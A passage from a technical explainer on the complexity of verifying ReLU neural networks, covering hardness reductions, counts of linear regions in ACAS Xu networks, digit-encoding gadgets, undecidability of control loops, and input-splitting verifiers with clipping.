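This spike equals 1 at x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side. Every edge gets a similar spike, which depends on the sum of two inputs and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4 on either side. If red node 1 and blue node 4 are connected, there is a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 5. The output is the sum of all the spikes.

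The node numbers must form a Sidon set, meaning that all their pairwise sums differ. If the red nodes were numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would also reward choosing 2 and 3, because both pairs add up to 5. A simple procedure builds Sidon sets quickly.

Suppose the edges are 1–4, 4–13, 1–13 and 2–8. At the input (1, 4, 13), three node spikes and three edge spikes each contribute 1, so the output is 6. If the edge 1–13 is missing, the output at this input is 5, and no other input gives a higher output. Suppose some input did give more than 5. At most six spikes can contribute, one per colour and one per pair of colours, and each is at most 1, so all six would have to be positive. The three node spikes would place each coordinate within 1/8 of a node's number, so each sum of two coordinates would lie within 1/4 of the sum of the two chosen numbers. These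 sums are distinct whole numbers, so an edge spike could be positive only if the two chosen nodes were connected. The input would therefore identify a clique, but the graph has none without the edge 1–13.

So the property "the output is at most 5.5" holds exactly when the graph has no clique with one node of each colour. For k colours, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if there is such a clique and at least 1 lower if there is not. The network has only k inputs and one hidden layer with 3(V + E) neurons, for a graph with V nodes and E edges.

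A verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than d would therefore find cliques faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. Enumeration already achieves an exponent proportional to d for any fixed number of layers, so if the hypothesis holds, other methods can improve the worst-case exponent by at most a constant factor. Such an improvement could still be useful, since halving an exponent of 30 would reduce 50^30 to about 3 × 10^25. Froese and colleagues leave open whether time n^(cd) with c below 1 is possible.

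Restricting the weights or the input box doesn't remove the difficulty. Each hidden neuron in the construction has only a few nonzero weights, none very large. Adding one input makes all biases unnecessary, so even a tiny box around the origin gives a hard problem, as in the earlier reduction from graph cuts.

### More layers, harder classes

For every fixed ℓ of at least 2, verifying networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The problem is W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer (ℓ = 2) and W[6]-hard for networks with seven layers, as in ACAS Xu.

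The proof for deeper networks replaces cliques with logical formulas. The network again has k inputs, each naming one variable to be set to true, so an input of 7 means that variable 7 is true. The first hidden layer uses spikes to decode these numbers, and each later layer evaluates one level of "and" or "or". If T is the sum of m values between 0 and 1, an "or" of those values is

ReLU(T) − ReLU(T − 1),

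which is positive as soon as one value is positive. An "and" is

ReLU(T − m + 1) − ReLU(T − m),

which is positive only if all m values are. A formula with more alternating levels needs more layers, and formulas with more levels are complete for higher classes of the W-hierarchy.

These results fix ℓ and let d grow, so they do not rule out an algorithm whose exponent is ℓ + d rather than (ℓ − 1)d. For ACAS Xu, the exponent would be 12 instead of 30. A separate theorem in the paper rules out such an algorithm under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by showing that the exponent must in general grow like (ℓ + d)². The theorem relies on the fact that depth can make verification hard even with one input.

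### How many regions do real networks have?

Each of the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons, which gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, conceivable activation patterns. Using the exact count of 2,369,936 pieces per layer instead of 50^5 lowers the region bound from 50^30 to about 2 × 10^38. No computer could list that many regions, so the bound alone cannot explain why verifiers succeed on these networks.

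Real networks have far fewer regions, and the depth-independent limit that Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 helps to explain why. For random weights and biases, under mild conditions, the average number of activation regions per unit of input volume is at most

(T·m)^d / d!,

where m is the total number of neurons and T is a constant that depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how widely the biases are spread. The reason that depth drops out is easiest to see with one input. A neuron switches wherever the graph of its weighted sum crosses zero. To cross many times, the graph would have to swing up and down repeatedly around exactly that level, and this is unlikely if slopes are moderate and biases are random. Each neuron therefore adds a few switches per unit of length, whichever layer it is in. For the whole input space, the authors estimate m^d/d! regions, the same as if all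 the neurons were in a single layer.

Their experiments agree with this. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted regions on planes through the input space. The count started near m²/2, dipped slightly during training, then recovered. They then tried to raise it by training a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorise random points in the plane with random labels, a task that should benefit from many regions. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for this network, while the worst-case bound is about 150 million. Training raised the count more when there was more to memorise, but never by more than a small constant factor.

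The theorem covers averages over random weights, and the paper notes that nothing guarantees the constant T stays small during training. The paper's counts also come from lines and planes in fairly small networks, because counting becomes slow as the number of dimensions grows.

For ACAS Xu, there are exact counts of the affine regions across all five input dimensions. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, split the input box neuron by neuron until the network was affine on every piece. On the box for the first of the ten standard safety properties, the 45 networks had between 39,810 and 1,295,596 regions. An older tool, NNV, finished 14 of the 45 networks within the five-hour limit and found the same counts for those 14.

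| How the regions of an ACAS Xu network are counted | Number |
|---|---|
| All activation patterns, 2^300 | 2 × 10^90 |
| Region bound, 50^30 | 9 × 10^50 |
| Exact number of pieces per layer, to the sixth power | 2 × 10^38 |
| Estimate of Hanin and Rolnick, 300^5/5! | 2 × 10^10 |
| Counted by Yang and colleagues in one property's box | 4 × 10^4 to 1.3 × 10^6 |

The drop from 10^10 to 10^6 is partly because the last row covers only a box within the input space, while the other rows cover all of it. The box cannot explain the gap of more than 30 orders of magnitude between the counts and the worst-case bound.

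Running time followed the number of regions closely. On a desktop computer with eight parallel processes, the program took 82 seconds for the network with the fewest regions and 39 minutes for the one with the most, or about two milliseconds per region in both cases. The second property uses the same box, so the program could reuse the stored regions, and checking it on all 45 networks took another 255 seconds.

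The number of regions also depends on where the input box is. The network with the fewest regions for the first property had the most for the third, 70,631, compared with 88 for another network. A network's size and number of inputs are therefore poor predictors of how many regions a particular property will involve.

The same paper's other tests used networks with three inputs, built by unrolling a controller and the system it controls over several time steps. Depth had no consistent effect on the number of regions in these networks. Networks with 9 and 14 layers each had 25,312 regions, although the deeper one had 865 more neurons. A 24-layer network had about half as many regions as a 19-layer one.

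*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) found a similar pattern using estimated counts for networks 128 neurons wide. The average rose from 4,399 regions with two hidden layers to about 7,060 with four, while the theoretical bound rose from 7 × 10^7 to 4 × 10^15. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that typically only a small part of the space of possible weights gives the maximum number of regions. It also cites a 2022 study in which regions became less dense as networks were trained by reinforcement learning.

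Even these modest counts overstate a verifier's work, because one good bound can prove a property over many regions at once. ReluVal, which splits the input box and bounds the network's output on each part, proved the first ACAS Xu property for all 45 networks in 467 seconds, while full enumeration by Yang and colleagues took 31,312 seconds. ReluVal needed 28,019 seconds for the second property, so bounding is not always faster than listing regions.

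For networks that take images, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate does not suggest that verification is easy. Once a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, their bound becomes 2^m, the number of all possible activation patterns for m neurons. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* also tests its region-walking method on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and only 60 hidden neurons, for which the bound is 2^60, or about 10^18. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method reached a definite answer for all 50 test images and found that 11 could be misclassified. With changes of up to 0.05, it sometimes found a misclassified image in the first region and sometimes only after walking through more than 10,000.

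## Can a network with a single input still be hard to verify?

A network with a single input can still be hard to verify if it can have any number of layers. Listing all its linear regions takes time of about n^(ℓ−1), which is polynomial for any fixed depth, but the exponent grows with depth. A deep network can also decode its single input into a long list of true-or-false choices.

When d = 1, every linear region is an interval, and a few neurons can create a huge number of them. Take a hidden layer with two neurons that computes

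t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

A layer of two ReLU neurons can compute a value t that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding t into a second copy of the layer gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Thirty copies use 60 neurons and divide the input range into 2^30 intervals, about a billion, with the output linear on each. Telgarsky used sawtooth networks like this in 2016 to show what depth adds to a network. Having many intervals doesn't by itself make verification hard, since we know the maximum of this function is 1. In a hardness proof, the intervals have to represent different candidate solutions to a hard problem.

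### Reading a number digit by digit

Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single input (d = 1) when depth is unlimited. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied by setting exactly k variables to true. Their earlier construction for that problem used one input per chosen variable. The new one encodes the k choices as the digits of a single whole number, and extra layers at the front of the network decode them.

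Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and k = 3. The input 472 then means that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true. To find the first digit, the network compares the input with 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Each comparison with a threshold T uses two neurons:

ReLU(2(x − T) + 1) − ReLU(2(x − T)).

This is 0 up to T − ½ and 1 from T onwards, so it rises from 0 to 1 between whole numbers. For the input 472, four of the nine comparisons give 1, so the nine outputs add up to the first digit, 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and compares the remaining 72 with 10, 20 and so on to find the 7. The formula-checking network from the previous section follows k such layers.

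An input such as 399.75 lands on a ramp and produces a first "digit" of 3.5. This does no harm, because the formula-checking network can give a positive output only if the formula has a solution, even when its inputs are not whole numbers.

The same construction works with more inputs, which can share the digits. With d inputs, about k/d layers are enough to read them, so a network with more inputs needs fewer layers. For d = 1, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers. Approximating the network's maximum within any constant factor is also hard. *Additive Models Explained* (2025), which studies the computational complexity of explaining a model's predictions, also proves the same basic result, NP-hardness for networks with one input and one output, by starting from a network whose inputs are all 0 or 1.

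Some questions about one-input networks remain easy at any depth. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for whether the output takes every real value. The test sets all biases to zero, which doesn't change the answer, and checks whether the outputs at x = 1 and x = −1 have opposite signs. This question also becomes NP-hard with two inputs.

### Digits that leave gaps

The digit-reading layers above need two neurons for almost every possible value of a digit, so the network gets wider as the formula gains variables. Keeping the network narrow requires digits with only two possible values.

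Binary digits are hard for a ReLU network to read, although they are the obvious choice. The first binary digit of x is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump at ½. It has to rise from 0 to 1 over an interval just below ½ that contains no valid input. For fractions with v binary digits, that interval can be at most 2^−v wide, so the minimum slope doubles with every extra digit. If the number of digits is unlimited, no such interval exists, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number.

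Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, write numbers in base 4 and allow only the digits 1 and 3, a device that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The gap from ½ to ¾ is there however many digits follow. The network can therefore read the first digit with

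lead(x) = 1 + ReLU(8x − 4) − ReLU(8x − 6),

which is 1 up to ½, climbs through the gap, and is 3 from ¾ onwards. Computing 4x − lead(x) then removes that digit and moves the others up one place. The same small block of neurons, with the same weights, can read every digit in turn. The digits 0 and 2 would leave a gap as well, but choosing 1 and 3 keeps 0 free to mean "no digit here".

Let 1 stand for true and 3 for false. The assignment X1 = true, X2 = false, X3 = true has the digits 1, 3, 1, so the input is

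x = 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

The first base-4 digit of 29/64 is 1 because 29/64 is below ½, which leaves 4 · 29/64 − 1 = 13/16. The second digit is 3 because 13/16 is above ¾, which leaves 4 · 13/16 − 3 = 1/4. The third digit is 1, which leaves 0. The eight assignments of three variables correspond to eight points between 21/64 and 63/64, at least 1/32 apart.

### Checking a formula with three neurons per layer

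To test a formula, the network stores two numbers, the encoded assignment x and a flag p, and processes one clause at a time. At the start of each clause it replaces p with ¾ + p/4, which raises the flag and shifts the results of earlier clauses into the lower digits. It then reads every digit of x and subtracts ¾ from p at the first digit that makes the clause true. The network has no room for a second copy of x, so it puts each digit back at the end of the number after reading it. After all the digits have been read, x is back to its starting value.

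The next table follows 29/64 through the two-clause formula used earlier, (X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3).

| Step | x afterwards | Flag p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 29/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 1 | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Read X1 = true, which satisfies clause 1 | 53/64 | 0 |
| Read X2 = false | 23/64 | 0 |
| Read X3 = true | 29/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 2 | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Read X1 = true | 53/64 | 3/4 |
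| Read X2 = false | 23/64 | 3/4 |
| Read X3 = true | 29/64 | 3/4 |

The output of ¾ shows that clause 2 failed. In base 4, the output has a 3 for each failed clause and a 0 for each satisfied one, so it is zero exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. For example, the input 21/64 makes all three variables true and gives an output of 0.

Each step needs two neurons for the calculation and one to carry the other number along, so three neurons per layer are enough. The depth grows in proportion to the number of clauses times the number of variables. If only valid encodings count as inputs, deciding whether some input makes the network output zero is therefore NP-complete at width 3.

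### Inputs that encode nothing

A property normally covers every number in a box, but almost no number between 0 and 1 is a valid encoding. For example, at x = 5/8, lead(x) is 2, which represents neither true nor false. The clause layers were not designed for such values, so we could not conclude anything about the formula from a zero output there.

The network cannot solve this by first moving each input to a valid encoding. The valid encodings are isolated points, and a continuous function that takes only isolated values on an interval must be constant. Bournez and colleagues instead add a part that detects bad inputs and penalises them. They call it a fractal gadget, and its ideal form is a function F from [0, 1] to itself:

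- If the first digit of x is 1, F(x) = 4x − 1.
- If the first digit is 3, F(x) = 4x − 3.
- If the first digit is 0 or 2, F(x) = 1.

So F removes a valid digit and sends everything else to 1. Because F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. For three variables, the network applies F three times. The valid input 29/64 goes to 13/16, then 1/4, then 0. The input 30/64 has the digits 1, 3, 2, so it goes to 7/8, then 1/2, then 1 because its third digit is invalid.

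After v applications, the result is zero at exactly the 2^v valid encodings of v variables. Each further application splits every zero into two, creating the self-similar pattern that gives the gadget its name. The repetition also keeps the network small, because marking 2^v points takes a number of layers proportional to v.

The ideal F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and at ¾, so a ReLU network has to replace each jump with a steep line over a strip of width ε. Within these strips the gadget takes every value between 0 and 1, and later steps turn some of these values into false zeros. With three variables, for example, the gadget wrongly accepts eight points just below ¼. Bournez and colleagues prove that every false zero lies very close to a shorter valid encoding, such as the one-digit number ¼. Further layers fill in the missing digits with 1s. An input close to ¼ then becomes nearly 21/64, which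 the clause layers test as the assignment that makes all variables true.

"Nearly" is good enough only if ε is tiny, because the later layers can magnify a small difference enormously. For m clauses and v variables, the proof sets

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mv + 2v + 2).

For two clauses and three variables this is about 2 × 10^−16, and for eight clauses and three variables it is about 10^−77. Writing such a number takes only a few hundred bits, so the translation from formula to network is still fast. But ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish ¼ − 10^−77 from ¼. The hardness proof applies to the exact network, not the rounded version a computer would run.

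The final output is the number of failed clauses plus the gadget's penalty. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the input that encodes it gives an output of exactly 0. Otherwise, the output is at least ½ on all of [0, 1]. Verifying that the output never falls below ½ is therefore equivalent to proving that the formula cannot be satisfied. The minimum output differs by at least ½ between the two cases, even though the weights must be exact.

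### Where the hardness begins

Verification with one input is NP-complete at width 4. The proof needs a fourth neuron in each layer to carry the penalty past the clause layers.

Verifying a single-input network takes polynomial time if each hidden layer has only one neuron. Each layer then applies a function that never switches between rising and falling, so the whole network never does either. Such a network with L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, or 202 for 100 layers, so a verifier can list them all.

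| Neurons per hidden layer | Only valid encodings as inputs | All inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The sawtooth at the start of this section shows that two neurons per layer are enough to create exponentially many intervals. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is NP-hard at width 2. For width 3, they tried to save a neuron by starting the clause flag at the penalty, but this gives wrong results for some inputs with a digit 2.

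### Applying one network again and again

A very deep network can consist of one block repeated many times. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a network of width 4 that takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become its next input. The problem has four inputs rather than one, but it uses the same digits.

They show that a suitable network of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One number holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position. A second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. Each move along the tape transfers a digit from one number to the other. The third number is working space. The fourth starts at 0, rises if the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls. The network checks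 only one digit per step because the tape can be unlimited in length.

The verification question is whether some starting point in a given box leads to a target box. Its difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the limit is small, in the sense that the verifier may take time polynomial in the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary number that can be enormous, such as 10^30, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which certificates and their checks may be exponentially long. Complexity theorists have proved that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.
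- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can always give the right answer. Such a program would also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The simulation must be exact because each move along the tape multiplies any error by 4. An error of 10^−16 exceeds 1 within 27 moves.

### Controllers that act in a loop

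A controller is a practical example of a network that runs repeatedly. At each step, it reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and issues a command that changes that state. Checking that the system stays safe for 20 steps amounts to checking 20 copies of the network in a row, with the plant between them. The number of inputs stays small, but the depth grows with every step. For a controller with three inputs and six hidden layers, and a linear plant, the exponent (ℓ − 1)d is 18 for one step and 360 for 20.

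With no time limit, whether a neural-network control loop reaches a given state is undecidable even for very simple systems. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a plant that only passes the controller's output back as the next state. The controller has three inputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop starts from a single known state. The inputs are the current line of a program and the values of two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction, such as adding 1 to a counter. Programs with two counters can perform any computation, so predicting whether the loop reaches a given state is as hard as predicting whether a program stops. The counters can grow without bound, whereas the four numbers in *Iterated Narrow Networks* always stay between 0 and 1.

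For a class of plants that includes systems switching between several linear behaviours, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that eventually finds a dangerous state if the loop can reach one. If the loop is safe, the procedure may run forever, because the problem is undecidable.

Tools for closed-loop systems therefore usually check a limited period and rely on an approximation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the problem is undecidable for any controller when the plant is non-linear, as aircraft motion in ACAS Xu is. Its method computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within the time limit. If this set includes no dangerous state, the system is safe for that period; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

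An exact calculation also takes more computation as the number of steps grows. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method whose description of the reachable states grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons over all steps. That total depends on the size of the starting region, the size of the network and the length of the run. A version that needs less computation ranks the unstable neurons and relaxes some of them.

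### Hand-built and trained networks

Having few inputs or few neurons per layer does not guarantee fast verification when depth is unlimited. But like the earlier hardness proofs, these theorems don't predict how long a trained network will take to verify, because the researchers chose every weight to make digits readable.

Random weights are very unlikely to behave this way. For one input, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of intervals grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons and moderate slopes would therefore average at most a few thousand intervals, which a verifier could list quickly. This limit does not apply to the digit-reading networks because their slope grows fourfold with every digit they remove.

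They are also sensitive to small errors. In a digit reader, an initial error of 0.0005, the noise level in Soltanalian's proof, grows to about ½ after five digits, which is enough to corrupt the sixth. That proof uses networks whose number of inputs grows with the formula, so it gives no reason to think that deep networks with one input stay hard to verify under noise.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. They find it consistent with reports that depth has the largest effect on how much computation complete verifiers need, although Yang and colleagues' region counts showed no such pattern.

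They also expect the problem to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, because such networks cannot magnify small differences into readable digits. Some training methods enforce this condition. Another open question is how the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, which they say governs complete solvers in practice.

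## How does input splitting work, and why does its cost grow exponentially with dimension?

When a network has few inputs, verifiers usually use input splitting instead of listing the network's linear regions. They cut the input box into smaller boxes until a quickly computed bound is tight enough on each one. Each additional input that needs cutting multiplies the number of boxes.

### The algorithm

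Input splitting is a form of branch and bound, a method that Land and Doig published in 1960 for optimisation problems. Bunel and colleagues showed that several early neural network verifiers were special cases of it. To prove that an output never exceeds a limit, the verifier keeps a list of boxes that still need a proof. The list starts with the whole input region, and the verifier repeats these steps:

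1. Take a box from the list and compute an upper bound on the output over that box.
2. If the bound does not exceed the limit, the property holds on the box, so drop it.
3. If the bound does exceed the limit, run the network on a few points in the box. If an output breaks the limit, stop and report that point as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise choose one input, cut its range in half, and add the two smaller boxes to the list.

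Once the list is empty, the dropped boxes together cover the whole region, which proves the property.

Bunel and colleagues always process the box with the worst bound first, because it is the most likely to contain a counterexample. The order affects the running time only when the property is false, since the verifier must process every box to prove a true property.

They also point out two advantages of input splitting over splitting on neurons. Narrowing the input range tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing one neuron's state may not tighten them in earlier layers. Both halves of a split box always contain real inputs, but some combinations of neuron states cannot occur, and a verifier that splits on neurons has to detect these.

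### Four pieces for the small network

The small network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) on the square from −1 to 1, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. Consider a box that reaches x1 = 1 and in which x2 runs from p to q. Interval arithmetic gives h1 ≤ 1 + q and h2 ≤ 1 − p, so

y ≤ 2 + (q − p) = 2 + w,

where w is the width of the box in the x2 direction. The whole square has w = 2 and gives the bound of 4 found earlier. Halving the range of x2 lowers the bound to 3, and halving it again lowers it to 2.5, which is enough.

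| Range of x2 | Largest h1 | Largest h2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The verifier computes seven bounds, one for the square, two for the halves and four for the quarters. It never cuts x1. Interval arithmetic was loose on the full square because it let x2 be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. In a piece of width w along x2, those two values can differ by at most w.

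Strictly speaking, input splitting is complete only when the worst output does not lie exactly on the limit. For example, the property y ≤ 2 is also true, but no number of cuts proves it this way, because the bound 2 + w is always more than 2. The triangle relaxation has the same problem at the corner x1 = x2 = 1, because x1 − x2 changes sign inside every box that contains the corner. The general loop of Bunel and colleagues therefore stops once its upper and lower bounds on the optimum differ by less than a small tolerance.

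### Many copies of the same network

We can extend the example to higher dimensions by adding up the outputs of k separate copies of the small network, each with its own x1 and x2. The combined network has 2k inputs and 2k hidden neurons. Its true maximum is 2k, and the property to verify is that its output is at most 2k + 0.5, so the margin is still 0.5.

Look only at the inputs where every copy has x1 = 1. A box that contains such an input gets the interval bound

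(2 + w1) + (2 + w2) + … + (2 + wk) = 2k + (w1 + … + wk),

where the w's are its widths in the k different x2 directions. The verifier can drop the box only if these widths add up to 0.5 or less. For a fixed total, a product of widths is largest when they are all equal, so the box covers a volume of at most (0.5/k)^k in the space of x2 values. That space is a cube of side 2, with volume 2^k. The number of boxes is therefore at least

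2^k / (0.5/k)^k = (4k)^k.

Cutting every x2 into 4k equal pieces achieves exactly this number. A verifier that only halves ranges needs slightly more boxes when 4k is not a power of two, for example 2,048 instead of 1,728 for three copies.

| Copies k | Inputs | Boxes needed, (4k)^k | Boxes if each copy is checked alone, 4k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,728 | 36 |
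| 4 | 8 | 65,536 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,200,000 | 100 |

Someone who noticed that the copies are independent could prove that each output stays below 2 + 0.5/k, using 4k pieces per copy. For five copies that takes 100 boxes. Input splitting misses this shortcut because a box fixes a range for every input at once, so it has to pair each piece of one copy with each piece of all the others. (Neuron splitting, the other search method, has to combine the states of the 2k neurons instead.)

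Part of the growth comes from keeping the margin at 0.5 while adding copies that each contribute error. If the margin grew in proportion to k, the same argument would give 4^k boxes, which is still exponential in k. For five copies, that is 1,024 boxes instead of 3.2 million.

### A general estimate

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for any network. Suppose that on a box of side w the computed bound exceeds the true maximum by at most C·w, where C is a constant for that network and bounding method. If the region has side r and the property holds with margin δ, boxes of side δ/C are small enough to drop. Each input then needs rC/δ pieces, which makes

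(rC/δ)^d

boxes in total. The dimension d is the exponent, while the network and the margin set the base.

For the small network with interval arithmetic, C = 1, r = 2 and δ = 0.5, so the base is 4. For k copies the errors add up, so C = k and the base is 4k, as in the table. The exponent is 2k rather than k because the estimate counts every input as needing cuts, although half of the inputs in the copies do not. The estimate also overstates the number of boxes because a box can remain large if the output on it stays far below the limit. For example, on the left half of the small network's square, plain interval arithmetic already gives y ≤ 2, so one box is enough there.

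The exponent does not depend on depth, unlike the exponent in the time needed to list all linear regions, but C can. In interval arithmetic, the range of a weighted sum is at most as wide as the widest input range times the sum of the absolute weights, and a ReLU never widens a range. Taking the largest such sum in each layer and multiplying across layers gives an upper limit on C, which can grow exponentially with depth. In the extreme case of the digit-reading networks with one input, the exponent is 1, but the slope grows fourfold with every digit removed, so the base becomes very large.

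The margin δ affects the number of boxes more strongly in higher dimensions. Halving δ doubles the base, which multiplies the number of boxes by 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 64 for six.

Input splitting is impractical for images because they have too many inputs. Halving every input's range once gives 2^5 = 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2^784, or about 10^236, for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. Splitting only a few pixels barely tightens the bound. If all 784 contribute equally to the error of an interval bound, halving one pixel's range removes 1/1,568 of the error and doubles the number of boxes. Removing a tenth of the error would take 157 cuts and produce about 10^47 boxes.

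### Choosing which input to cut

The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Bunel and colleagues compared it with a rule that quickly estimates the bounds of the two halves that cutting each input would produce, then cuts the input whose worse half has the best bound.

On the small network, cutting x1 first leaves the right half with a bound of 4, while cutting x2 first lowers the bound to 3 on both halves. The second rule therefore picks x2 and finishes after computing seven bounds. The longest-side rule starts with a tie, and if it breaks ties in favour of x1, it computes 13 bounds. A good rule can lower the effective exponent by leaving some inputs uncut, but cannot lower it below the number of inputs that need cutting.

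In tests on 20 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, the rule that tries splitting every input needed about a tenth as many boxes as the longest-side rule. But each decision takes more computation as the dimension grows, because the rule computes two extra bounds per input. That is ten for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. ReluVal, an earlier tool, chooses which input to split using the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs.

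### Tighter bounds

A tighter bound reduces C, and the gain also depends on dimension: halving C divides the estimated number of boxes by 2^d.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a verifier that can use zonotopes instead of interval arithmetic. With zonotopes, the verifier writes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so terms that come from the same input, such as the x2 terms of the small network, can cancel.

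The triangle relaxation keeps the same kind of link to the inputs, and its error shrinks quickly as boxes get smaller. The error is largest at z = 0, where the relaxation allows an output up to −ul/(u − l) too high. This is at most a quarter of the width of the neuron's range, and it disappears once the neuron can no longer switch inside the box. On the small network, a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation can cut x1 at 0, which finishes the left half with a bound of 4/3, and then cut the right half at 0.5, which gives two boxes with bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. This takes five bounds instead of seven.

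Each of these bounds takes longer to compute, so there is a tradeoff between the number of boxes and the time per box. Bunel and colleagues' best method took about 1.8 seconds per box on the ACAS Xu networks. It recomputed the limits of every neuron with a linear programming solver. Planet, the tool that introduced the triangle relaxation, took 0.0015 seconds per subproblem but solved fewer properties.

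### Clipping

A linear bound can prove a property on part of the input box even when it fails to prove it on the whole box. On the full square, the triangle relaxation showed that y ≤ x1 + 2. The largest value of x1 + 2 is 3, which is too loose to prove the property, so an ordinary verifier splits the box. But x1 + 2 exceeds 2.5 only where x1 is more than 0.5, so the bound already proves the property on the other three quarters of the square.

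Clipping uses this information to shrink the box to the part where x1 is at least 0.5. Computing the bound again on the smaller box finishes the proof without any cuts, as Ehlers's tightening method did. *Clip-and-Verify* introduced a version that needs only one short formula per input. The verifier sets all the other inputs to the values that leave this one the most room, then solves for its new limit.

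The copies show why clipping gets weaker as inputs are added. With two copies, a counterexample would need the two x1 values to add up to more than 0.5. Each is at most 1, so the other must be above −0.5, and clipping removes a quarter of its range. With three copies, the sum must still exceed 0.5, but two of the values can add up to 2, so the third only has to be above −1.5. Its range starts at −1, so clipping removes nothing.

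Cutting first can make clipping useful again. If the verifier cuts the first copy's x1 at 0, the other two values must each be above −0.5 in the half where x1 is negative. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore cuts a box and then clips both halves, using the linear function already computed for the whole box.

This version, called relaxed clipping, replaces the unproved part with the smallest box around it. Complete clipping keeps the exact slanted edge and, for each neuron it treats, computes the largest and smallest weighted sum over the unproved part. With one linear constraint, sorting one ratio per input gives the exact answer, as in the greedy solution to the fractional knapsack problem. With several constraints, the verifier handles one at a time, which gives safe but not always optimal limits. On a hard ACAS Xu property, this took 0.0028 seconds per call, compared with about 2.5 seconds for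 the commercial solver Gurobi, and the average error was below 0.001.

The next table shows totals for three groups of competition problems, all run on the same type of machine with one graphics processor. The Lyapunov problems concern the stability of controllers and come from an older competition set. NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as database indexes.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after each cut | Complete clipping |
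|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | 142.3 million boxes, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million boxes, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million boxes, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduces the number of boxes much more than the running time. It removed 96% of the boxes in the Lyapunov problems but cut the running time by only 27%, and it made the verifier slower on NN4Sys.

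Most of the reduction in boxes and time from clipping on ACAS Xu comes from a couple of hard properties. One needed 5.5 million boxes without clipping, about three quarters of the benchmark's total, and 112,000 with complete clipping. Another ran out of time without clipping and took seven seconds with it. The remaining properties needed about 12,600 boxes on average without clipping and 6,400 with it, and took about one second either way.

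### Results from two inputs to 784

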